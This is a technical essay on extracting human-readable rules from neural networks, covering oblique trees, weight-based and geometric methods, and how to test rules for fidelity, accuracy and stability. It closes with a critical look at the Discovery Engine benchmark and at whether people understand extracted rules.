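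An oblique decision tree, which tests a weighted sum at each node, avoids listing every cell. Paths that end in the same class are joined by "or". *Towards Interpretable ANNs* compares two ways to build such trees from ReLU networks. The exact conversion preserved the network's structure and fidelity better, while the other, which passes information from the hidden layers to an ordinary tree learner, gave the most compact rules.

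*ORCAID* (2026) applies oblique trees to deep reinforcement-learning policies, which are networks that choose actions such as how far to turn a joint. It first compresses the inputs into a few combined variables. To propose a split, it picks as many random data points as there are combined variables and calculates the hyperplane through them. It keeps the split that lets a separate linear model on each side fit the actions best. Using data points instead of boundary points makes sense for continuous actions, which have no class boundary to search for, but unlike HYPINV, the tree doesn't use the network's slopes.

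An oblique tree can also be converted back into a neural network. *A Geometrical Approach to Constructing Neural Networks for Perfect Training-set Classification* gives each hyperplane a unit in the first layer, each leaf an "and" unit in the second, and each class an "or" unit in the third. A rule set with hundreds of hyperplanes is therefore a neural network in different notation. Extracted rules are easier to understand than the original network only if they use few hyperplanes or each hyperplane is meaningful on its own.

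### Reading a weighted sum

Setiono and Liu's *NeuroLinear*, unlike HYPINV, uses the network's weights to derive rules. It prunes unimportant connections, groups each hidden unit's outputs into a few intervals and converts the limits of those intervals into inequalities on the inputs. On heart disease data, pruning left two hidden units and ten connections. The rules matched the pruned network's accuracy, at 86.1% on the training data and 80.0% on the test data.

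For men, the rules predict no heart disease if

blood pressure + 21.87 × ST depression ≤ 53.95 + adjustments

ST depression is a measurement from an electrocardiogram. The five adjustments are fixed numbers, from -47.83 to 138.20, and each applies if the patient has a certain characteristic. For women, 90.07 replaces 53.95.

Setiono and Liu simplify the rules by fixing the characteristics, which gives up to 24 separate cases. With no adjustments, the limit is 53.95 for a man and 90.07 for a woman. Blood pressure in the dataset is never below 94 and ST depression is never negative, so no patient can meet either condition, and the rules predict heart disease whatever the two measurements are. In another case the limit is 124.97, and there is a trade-off between the measurements. A man with a blood pressure of 100 gets a negative prediction only if his ST depression is at most about 1.14. A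 reader could easily miss this difference without checking the range of each input.

This inequality has seven terms because Setiono and Liu pruned the network first. HYPINV leaves the network unchanged, and a gradient normally gives every input some weight. Dropping the small weights makes a rule shorter but shifts its hyperplane, so the experimenter has to measure fidelity again.

*Sparse Oblique Rule Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles* (2026) instead builds short weighted sums from the start, choosing each inequality with a regression that favours few inputs. Taking logarithms of the inputs also lets the method express ratios. For example, log x1 - log x2 > log 2 means that x1 is more than twice x2. The paper acknowledges that its measure of complexity mainly reflects the effort of remembering a rule and leaves out the extra mental arithmetic that weighted sums require. Comparing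 oblique rules with ordinary threshold rules by length therefore understates the effort of using the oblique ones.

Weighted sums are easier to remove when every input is a category. Lal and Mithal list the combinations of categories that switch each ReLU on, then carry these lists forward through the network. In their example, a small network classifies tomatoes as ripe or not by colour and size. Its weighted sums reduce to "ripe if red and medium, or red and big", which matches the network on every input. Numeric inputs must be divided into ranges first, and the number of combinations can grow rapidly with the size of the network.

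### Computing flat pieces from the weights

HYPINV can describe only the parts of the boundary that its searches reach. Melnik and Pollack's (1999) Decision Intersection Boundary Algorithm instead calculates all the decision regions from the weights. It works on networks of threshold units, which switch abruptly between two values. Each unit in the first hidden layer switches at a hyperplane, so the class can change only where an input crosses one. The algorithm finds where these hyperplanes intersect, then tests which of the resulting corners and edges have different classes around them.

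One network with 80 hidden units had learned to recognise points inside a circle. The algorithm found a good approximation of the circle, but it also found regions at least 50 units away that the network wrongly classified as inside it. A boundary search that starts from training points would probably miss these regions.

Another network used three economic inputs to predict whether the S&P 500 would rise or fall in the next month. It was right more than 80% of the time on its training data, but it divided the area containing the data into 28 decision regions, most of them tiny. Melnik and Pollack conclude that it had enclosed scattered examples instead of finding a regular pattern and probably wouldn't predict new months well. A faithful set of inequalities could contain the same information, but readers would have to notice the fragmentation themselves.

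The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Melnik and Pollack also trained the networks with smooth S-shaped units and then treated those units as thresholds, so the regions are exact for the thresholded network but only approximate for the one they trained.

*Explanation from Neural Networks* (Corbett-Clark, 1998) replaces each smooth unit's S-shaped curve with a series of straight segments. The boundary is then made of flat pieces, and using more segments brings it closer to the original. The method then looks for rules based on city-block distance from a prototype, which is the sum of the absolute differences in each input. Such a rule may leave some inputs unexplained, but the explanations it does give are meant to be safe.

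In the example network, the rule "class 1 if the city-block distance from (1, 1) is below 0.75" is the same as x1 + x2 > 1.25, because no input exceeds 1. The rule covers 60% of class 1 and no class 0 inputs. Many people would find "close to this typical case" easier to understand than a weighted sum, although (1, 1) may not resemble any real case. Corbett-Clark's final explanations used two rules each for heart disease and diabetes, and either five or two for breast cancer.

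ReLU networks need no such approximation because they are made of linear pieces. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes the region covered by each piece as a set of inequalities, one per hidden unit. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026) notes that listing all regions is intractable, so existing methods search limited parts of the input space. Exact methods therefore have a coverage problem similar to HYPINV's.

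*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) proves that deciding whether a set of oblique rules holds for a network on every input is co-NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to verify, but every known method of proving that none exists can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Reaching a target fidelity on a sample with HYPINV is therefore much easier than proving that its rules have no exceptions.

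### Rules in an internal representation

A boundary with many pieces in the input space can be much simpler inside the network. The rule for the example network takes three inequalities in x1 and x2 but only one in the hidden units, h1 + h2 > 0.25.

Lam, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Methods, Systems, and Media for Deep Neural Network Interpretation via Rule Extraction*, a patent application, use this idea for image classifiers. They cut the network in two at a chosen layer. The first part turns each image into internal activations, and the second part turns those into a class. The method then works as follows:

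1. Choose a seed image and a set of contrasting images that the network puts in another class.
2. Bisect between the seed's activations and those of each contrasting image to find where the class changes.
3. Calculate a hyperplane at each crossing.
4. Select a few hyperplanes that together enclose activations of the seed's class and exclude the others.

In the example network, the input (0.9, 0.6) has hidden activations (0.4, 0.1), and (0.3, 0.3) has (0, 0). The midpoint of these activations, (0.2, 0.05), happens to lie on the boundary. The slope there is 8 for both hidden units, which gives the rule h1 + h2 > 0.25. In a deep network, a boundary point found halfway between two sets of activations may not correspond to any possible image.

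Selecting the hyperplanes is hard because the usefulness of each one depends on which others are selected. Among the three input inequalities in the earlier table, x1 + x2 > 1.25 is the best single choice, with a fidelity of 81.3%. Adding either of the others raises fidelity to 90.6%, but x1 > 0.75 and x2 > 0.75 together reach 96.9%. A program that adds the best inequality at each step therefore misses the best pair.

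*Finding Representative Interpretations on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes a closely related problem: choosing hyperplanes that enclose as many images as possible while admitting only a limited number from other classes. It proves that the number of images excluded is submodular, meaning that a new hyperplane excludes fewer additional images the more hyperplanes are already in place. Lam and colleagues use an optimisation method designed for submodular functions.

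If the network is split just before the final weighted sum, a single hyperplane separates any two classes exactly, but that rule only restates the last layer. It does not explain the earlier layers, which do all the difficult computation. Splitting at an earlier layer leaves less unexplained but usually requires more hyperplanes.

Inequalities on internal activations are hard for people to interpret, so Lam and colleagues turn each selected hyperplane into a heatmap. They weight each activation map, a grid of values from one filter, by the hyperplane's average slope over that grid and add the results. Overlaid on the image, the heatmap marks the areas that matter most for that piece of the boundary. A doctor could then see which part of a scan affected the decision, but not whether the network was responding to its shape, brightness or texture.

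## Testing rules against the network and against data

An extracted rule can be used as a description of the network or as a claim about the world, and the two uses need different tests. We can check how well the rule describes the network by comparing their answers on the same inputs. Testing it as a claim about the world means comparing its answers with outcomes in fresh data, without using the network. A separate comparison, between the network's answers and recorded outcomes, shows how well the network itself matches the world.

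The rule that best matches a network may not be the most accurate. The example network assigns class 1 when x1 > 0.75, x2 > 0.75 or x1 + x2 > 1.25. Suppose an input actually belongs to class 1 exactly when x1 or x2 is above 0.75, and the network learned the diagonal condition by mistake. On inputs spread evenly over the square, the three inequalities together have perfect fidelity and 96.9% accuracy, while the shorter rule "class 1 if x1 > 0.75 or x2 > 0.75" has 96.9% fidelity and perfect accuracy. The three inequalities are better for auditing the network because they expose its mistake, but the shorter rule is better for predicting class 1.

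### Measures

Fidelity and accuracy can both be high for a useless rule. In a hepatitis C dataset discussed below, 540 of the 615 records belong to blood donors, so the rule "nobody has hepatitis C" is right 87.8% of the time even though it is wrong about every patient. Experimenters should therefore report both measures for each class and compare them with those of the best rule that always gives the same answer.

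Coverage is the share of inputs to which at least one rule applies. The rule "class 1 if x1 > 0.75", with no default for other inputs, always agrees with the example network where it applies. But it covers only a quarter of the square and 53% of class 1.

The number and length of the rules give a rough idea of how hard they are to read. Written as a tree, the shorter rule above becomes three rules with five conditions in total. Both counts are necessary because an m-of-n test or a weighted sum can combine many inputs in a single rule.

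Stability is how much the rules stay the same when the experimenter repeats the process. For example, the earlier prototypes (0.2, 0.2) and (1, 1) can produce either "class 1 if x1 > 0.6" or "class 1 if x2 > 0.6", which agree on only 52% of the square. Comparing the rules' decisions is more informative than comparing only the features they mention. If x1 and x2 were nearly equal in all real cases, the two rules would agree on almost all of those cases despite sharing no feature.

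It helps to vary the search seed and the network separately. Rules that change with the seed don't reliably describe even one network. If the rules change only when the experimenter retrains the network from new starting weights, each set may describe its own network well, but no set is a safe basis for a claim about the world.

Alalawi (2026), in *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, trained five types of model on the 615 hepatitis C records and compared the features each relied on, using LIME and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input features. The three tree-based models ranked the features in almost the same order, with correlations between 0.923 and 0.958. But for the same model and disease stage, the top five features from SHAP and the top five from LIME had between one and four in common. Although these are feature rankings rather than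 rules, rule extraction has the same problem, because the choice of method can change the explanation even when the model stays fixed.

Alalawi also shows how unreliable a single test can be on so little data. Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, scored 0.790 on one test set and averaged 0.598 over five. The score weights all four classes equally, but the three disease stages have only 21 to 30 records each, so a test set with a fifth of the data contains about four to six patients per stage.

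### Where fidelity is measured

The shorter rule disagrees with the example network only in the triangle beyond the diagonal, where x1 and x2 are both below 0.75 but their sum is above 1.25. The rule's fidelity is therefore 1 minus the share of test inputs in that triangle.

| Test inputs | Share in the triangle | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over the square | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| Pairs just either side of the boundary, spread evenly along it | 13.1% | 86.9% |
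| Real cases, if 40% of them fall in the triangle | 40% | 60% |

The rule and the network are the same in every row. If the network is a medical test and the triangle contains the borderline patients whom doctors refer for it, the relevant figure is 60%. A fidelity score means little without a description of the inputs used to measure it.

Fidelity measured on the searched points is biased, partly because the learner fitted the rule to them. For instance, the tree learned earlier from four boundary points agrees with the network on all four but not everywhere in the square.

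Fresh points from the same search can also mislead, because they are not typical inputs. Prototypes can make a rule look too accurate, since they usually lie far from the boundary, where even a crude rule such as "class 1 if x1 > 0.6" is right. Fidelity measured on boundary points can be too low. Suppose a rule has all three inequalities but sets each threshold 0.02 too high. It agrees with the network on 97.5% of the square, but on pairs of points 0.01 either side of the boundary, it gets every class 1 point wrong, so its fidelity there is 50%.

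### A fair test

A better test uses held-out real inputs and a separate set of boundary inputs:

1. Set aside part of the real data before training the network. Don't use it to train, to start searches, to model which inputs are realistic or to choose between rules.
2. Train the network, run the search and learn the rules from the rest.
3. On the held-out inputs, measure the rules' fidelity and the accuracy of both the rules and the network.
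4. Find new boundary pairs, starting from held-out inputs and with a different seed. A different search method is better still, such as bisection if the rules came from gradient search.
5. Measure fidelity on the boundary pairs and state how far they lie from the boundary.
6. Repeat everything from step 2 with other seeds and retrained networks.

The results from steps 3 and 5 should stay separate, because their average would depend on how many boundary pairs the experimenter added. The held-out inputs show how often the rules misrepresent the network in ordinary use, and the boundary pairs help locate the errors. In the example, every disagreement lies on the class 1 side of the diagonal, so the experimenter can identify the missing inequality.

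The held-out set also has to be large enough. A test on 100 inputs drawn uniformly at random from the square has about a 4% chance of missing the triangle, in which case the measured fidelity would be perfect. In general, if n random inputs produce no disagreement, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of disagreement is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below 1% therefore takes about 300 inputs with no disagreement.

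### The Discovery Engine

Some developers extract rules from a network to learn about the world rather than about the network. Leap Laboratories, a London company, built the Discovery Engine for this purpose. *Benchmarking the Discovery Engine* (Foxabbott, Tagade and colleagues, 2025) describes how the engine cleans a table of data, trains several types of model, and picks the best. It then extracts patterns from that model and writes a report. A pattern is a set of conditions on a few features that goes with a change in the outcome, such as a higher average or greater odds of one class.

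The system sorts its patterns into "discoveries", which have strong support in the available data, and "hypotheses", which come from the model's predictions beyond the data and are suggestions for further research. The distinction is useful because a hypothesis depends entirely on the model being right where there are few or no examples, and networks can make wrong predictions with high confidence there.

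Leap Laboratories has published little about how the extraction works. Foxabbott and colleagues mention "novel techniques", the abstract of the system paper, *The Discovery Engine* (2025), refers to "state-of-the-art interpretability techniques", and the company calls its algorithms proprietary. Tagade and Rumbelow co-wrote the benchmark paper, and an earlier Leap software package generated prototypes from image classifiers, but neither fact is evidence that the Discovery Engine uses prototypes or boundary points. The best model was tree-based on three of the five benchmark datasets, so gradient search alone could not have supplied the patterns for those three.

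### The five benchmark datasets

Foxabbott and colleagues compared the Discovery Engine's models with the best ones in five published studies and reported one or two patterns from each dataset.

| Dataset | Published model | Discovery Engine | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis C | 91.5% accuracy | 97.7% accuracy | High AST with ALP between 50 and 66: more hepatitis C |
| Concrete strength | Error of 3.26 MPa | Error of 0.28 (no unit) | Little slag with an aggregate-to-cement ratio of 9.9 to 11.1: weaker concrete |
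| Climate beliefs | Average R² of 0.47 | Average R² of 0.49 | Low trust in science in a high-risk country: less belief in climate change |
| Ozone | Average R² of 0.54 | Average R² of 0.65 | Warm climate with high nitrogen oxide levels: more ozone |
| Hearing loss | 89.1% accuracy | 89.3% accuracy | Middle age with low blood lead or high vitamin E intake: less hearing loss |

The Discovery Engine's advantage is most convincing on ozone, where it has a higher R² on 14 of 15 measures. The models are practically tied on hearing loss. The climate averages include a score of 0.74 that Foxabbott and colleagues describe elsewhere as a classification accuracy, which doesn't belong in an average of R² values. Without that outcome, the Discovery Engine still has a small lead, averaging 0.40 against 0.38.

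The comparison for concrete strength is more doubtful. The published error is in megapascals (MPa), the unit of strength, but the 0.28 has no unit. *High-Performance Concrete Strength Regression Based on Machine Learning with Feature Contribution Visualization* (Zhen, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports results on the standard concrete dataset that can help check the comparison. One of the paper's models had an R² of about zero, which means it did no better than always guessing the average strength. Its error was 17 MPa, roughly the standard deviation of the strengths. The paper's best model had an R² of 0.92 and an error of 4.8 MPa.

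If the 0.28 were in megapascals, the Discovery Engine's R² would be about 0.9997, while the best earlier result that Zhen and colleagues cite is 0.967. If the software had divided the strengths by their standard deviation, as is common when training neural networks, 0.28 would correspond to about 4.8 MPa and an R² of 0.92, which is ordinary for this dataset and worse than the published 3.26. Foxabbott and colleagues don't say which applies, but they list automatic scaling among their data preparation steps, so the second explanation is much more likely.

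The unit also affects the interpretation. In the published study, age and the water-to-cement ratio mattered most, while the Discovery Engine's network relied mainly on slag and two ratios involving aggregate. Foxabbott and colleagues attribute the difference to their network's better performance, which they think reflects patterns the published model missed. If the network actually performs worse, its different ranking may be a mistake.

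### The hepatitis C pattern

Doctors measure the enzymes AST and ALP in blood tests. Foxabbott and colleagues report that hepatitis C is much more common among people whose AST is in the top 20% and whose ALP is between 50 and 66 units per litre. On its own, ALP in this range is associated with a lower risk, and earlier research had linked the disease only to ALP above 120. The researchers suggest the pattern may point to an unknown interaction between the two enzymes.

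Their statistical test compares people who meet the conditions with the whole sample. This cannot establish an interaction between AST and ALP, because high AST alone is a strong sign of the disease. Suppose that 60 of the 123 people with the highest AST are patients, and that 20 of the 123 have ALP in the stated range, of whom 10 are patients. The rate in this group is 50%, against 12% in the whole sample, and the difference is highly significant. But the rate among the other people with high AST is 49%, so the ALP condition adds almost nothing. A test of the interaction would have to compare ALP's effect in people with high AST to its effect in everyone else.

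The accuracy figures are not comparable either. Fan, Lu and Sun (2023), in *IHCP*, obtained the 91.5% when predicting deaths in a separate set of 155 patients. Those records don't include GGT, one of the three most important blood markers in the Discovery Engine's model, so the 97.7% must come from other data. It probably comes from the 615 records in Fan, Lu and Sun's main experiment, on which they report 99.4%.

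That figure is probably too high as well. Only 75 of the 615 people had the disease, so Fan, Lu and Sun added 465 synthetic patients to balance the classes before splitting the data into training and test sets. Each synthetic patient is a blend of similar real ones, so a synthetic patient in the test data could be a near-copy of people in the training data.

Even a more accurate rule might only detect liver damage, because everyone without hepatitis C in this dataset was a blood donor or suspected blood donor. These records cannot be used to test whether the rule would distinguish hepatitis C from another liver disease.

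### Patterns that arise by chance

Foxabbott and colleagues say that the system validates discoveries "using the available data", but they do not say that it holds back any records for this purpose. The system does use held-out data to check its models for overfitting, but this does not check each pattern.

Searching for patterns and testing them on the same records will produce false discoveries. Ten blood markers, each divided into ten ranges, give 4,500 possible patterns with two conditions. Even if none of the markers were related to the disease, about 225 of these patterns would pass the usual 5% significance test. Gençay (2026) formalizes this point for trading strategies in *What survives honest evaluation?* and shows why a hypothesis fixed in advance needs less evidence than one found by brute search.

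A later product, Leap Laboratories' *Disco*, addresses this problem by training its models on part of the data and testing every pattern on the rest, with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction for multiple tests. This correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises with its rank. With five patterns and a 5% target, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. If the p-values are 0.003, 0.012, 0.021, 0.20 and 0.60, the first three patterns pass. Under standard assumptions, the expected share of false patterns among those that pass is at most 5%.

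When a dataset is small, the held-out part may contain too few cases to test a pattern well. A fifth of the hepatitis C records would cover about 15 patients, and perhaps only two or three of them would meet both conditions of a pattern.

Leap Laboratories reports that, of 18 data-analysis tools it tested on a dataset with known patterns, only Disco found them all. Planting patterns is a good way to test such a system, but the number of false patterns it returns matters as much as the number of planted ones it finds. A reader of Leap's essay *Scientific discovery in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025) suggests checking for false patterns by running the whole analysis on randomised data and counting how many patterns it still finds.

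### Findings about the model and findings about the world

Another reader of the essay points out that treating an extracted pattern as a discovery assumes that the pattern describes the model correctly and that the model has captured the process that produced the data. The reader considers the first assumption almost certainly false and the second probably false.

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, argue similarly that research that takes trained networks apart explains the model rather than the world, and that good predictions don't show that a model has learned the real mechanism. Their clearest example is a study by Vafa and colleagues, in which models trained on planetary orbits predicted the planets' paths accurately but had not learned Newton's laws. Rules extracted from such a model with perfect fidelity would describe whatever it used to make its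 predictions, not Newton's laws.

Posner and colleagues also discuss models of gene activity in single cells, whose internal patterns reflect which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes control others. However, researchers have found features in protein models that correspond to known binding sites and structural motifs. They could recognise these features because biologists already knew about the sites and motifs, so a feature that matched nothing known would need to be confirmed some other way.

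A rule can be tested on new data, wherever it came from. If "high AST and ALP between 50 and 66" predicts hepatitis C in new patients, it doesn't matter whether the rule came from a network, a doctor or a guess. Its fidelity to the network doesn't matter for this test either. The shorter rule in the opening example is true of the world even though it misdescribes the network.

Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page describes a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from blood samples. Goodfire, an interpretability company, found that the model relied mainly on the lengths of DNA fragments. It built a simple classifier based on this finding, which it says also worked on an independent group of people and outperformed earlier kinds of marker. An independent group is a stronger test than held-out records from the original study, because those records share any quirks in how the study chose its patients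 or ran its blood tests.

New survey data can confirm a rule's predictions but not its causal claims. For example, a survey could confirm that people with less lead in their blood have less hearing loss, but not that lowering someone's lead level protects their hearing, because people with more lead may differ in other ways, such as working in noisy factories. Establishing the causal claim takes an experiment, or at least a study designed to rule out such differences.

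Testing on held-out data also can't show that a pattern is trivial. Leap Laboratories warns users to remove columns that define the outcome, such as revenue and cost when the outcome is profit. The rule "high revenue and low cost mean high profit" will pass every test on fresh data. As a related check, the reader who listed the two assumptions proposes adding an artificial column that correlates with the outcome but was created after data collection. This column cannot be a cause, so if the system ranks it as important, the system's other findings may not be causal either.

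### Whether people understand the rules

Few studies directly test whether people understand extracted rules, and most measure the size of the rule set instead. Adilova, Kamp and colleagues (2023), in *Re-interpreting rules interpretability*, point out that a tree or rule set that imitates a network closely may have hundreds of nodes or rules, too many for anyone to take in. They also warn that the tree or rule set may reach the same answers as the network by a different logic. Even someone who understands every rule may then be wrong about how the network works.

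In experiments on how to display rules, people did better when the conditions on the same feature were lined up in a column, with all the limits on x1, for instance, one below another. Graphics also helped, but less. These experiments used small rule sets, so they don't show that a good layout can make a large one usable.

Adilova and colleagues propose merging similar rules into broader ones and tracking the exceptions. In their example, one rule predicts a walk of 35 to 40 minutes when the wind is below 5 km/h, and another predicts 30 to 35 minutes when it is between 5 and 10 km/h. The merged rule predicts 30 to 40 minutes for any wind up to 10 km/h. A third rule, which predicts 25 to 30 minutes for winds of 8 to 10 km/h, is an exception because the merged rule covers its wind range but gives a different prediction. The merged rule covers four rules, counting itself, and is consistent with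 three of them, so its "coherence coefficient" is 0.75.

This coefficient counts rules, not cases. If most walks took place in winds of 8 to 10 km/h, the single exception could matter more than the three rules that fit. Anyone who simplifies rules this way should measure fidelity again on held-out inputs.

Researchers could test understanding more directly by showing people the rules and asking them to predict the network's answer on new inputs. They could then compare these people's accuracy and speed with those of people who saw only examples, to see whether the rules helped. The test would also reveal errors that counting conditions cannot, such as people overlooking that a weighted sum can never fall below its threshold.
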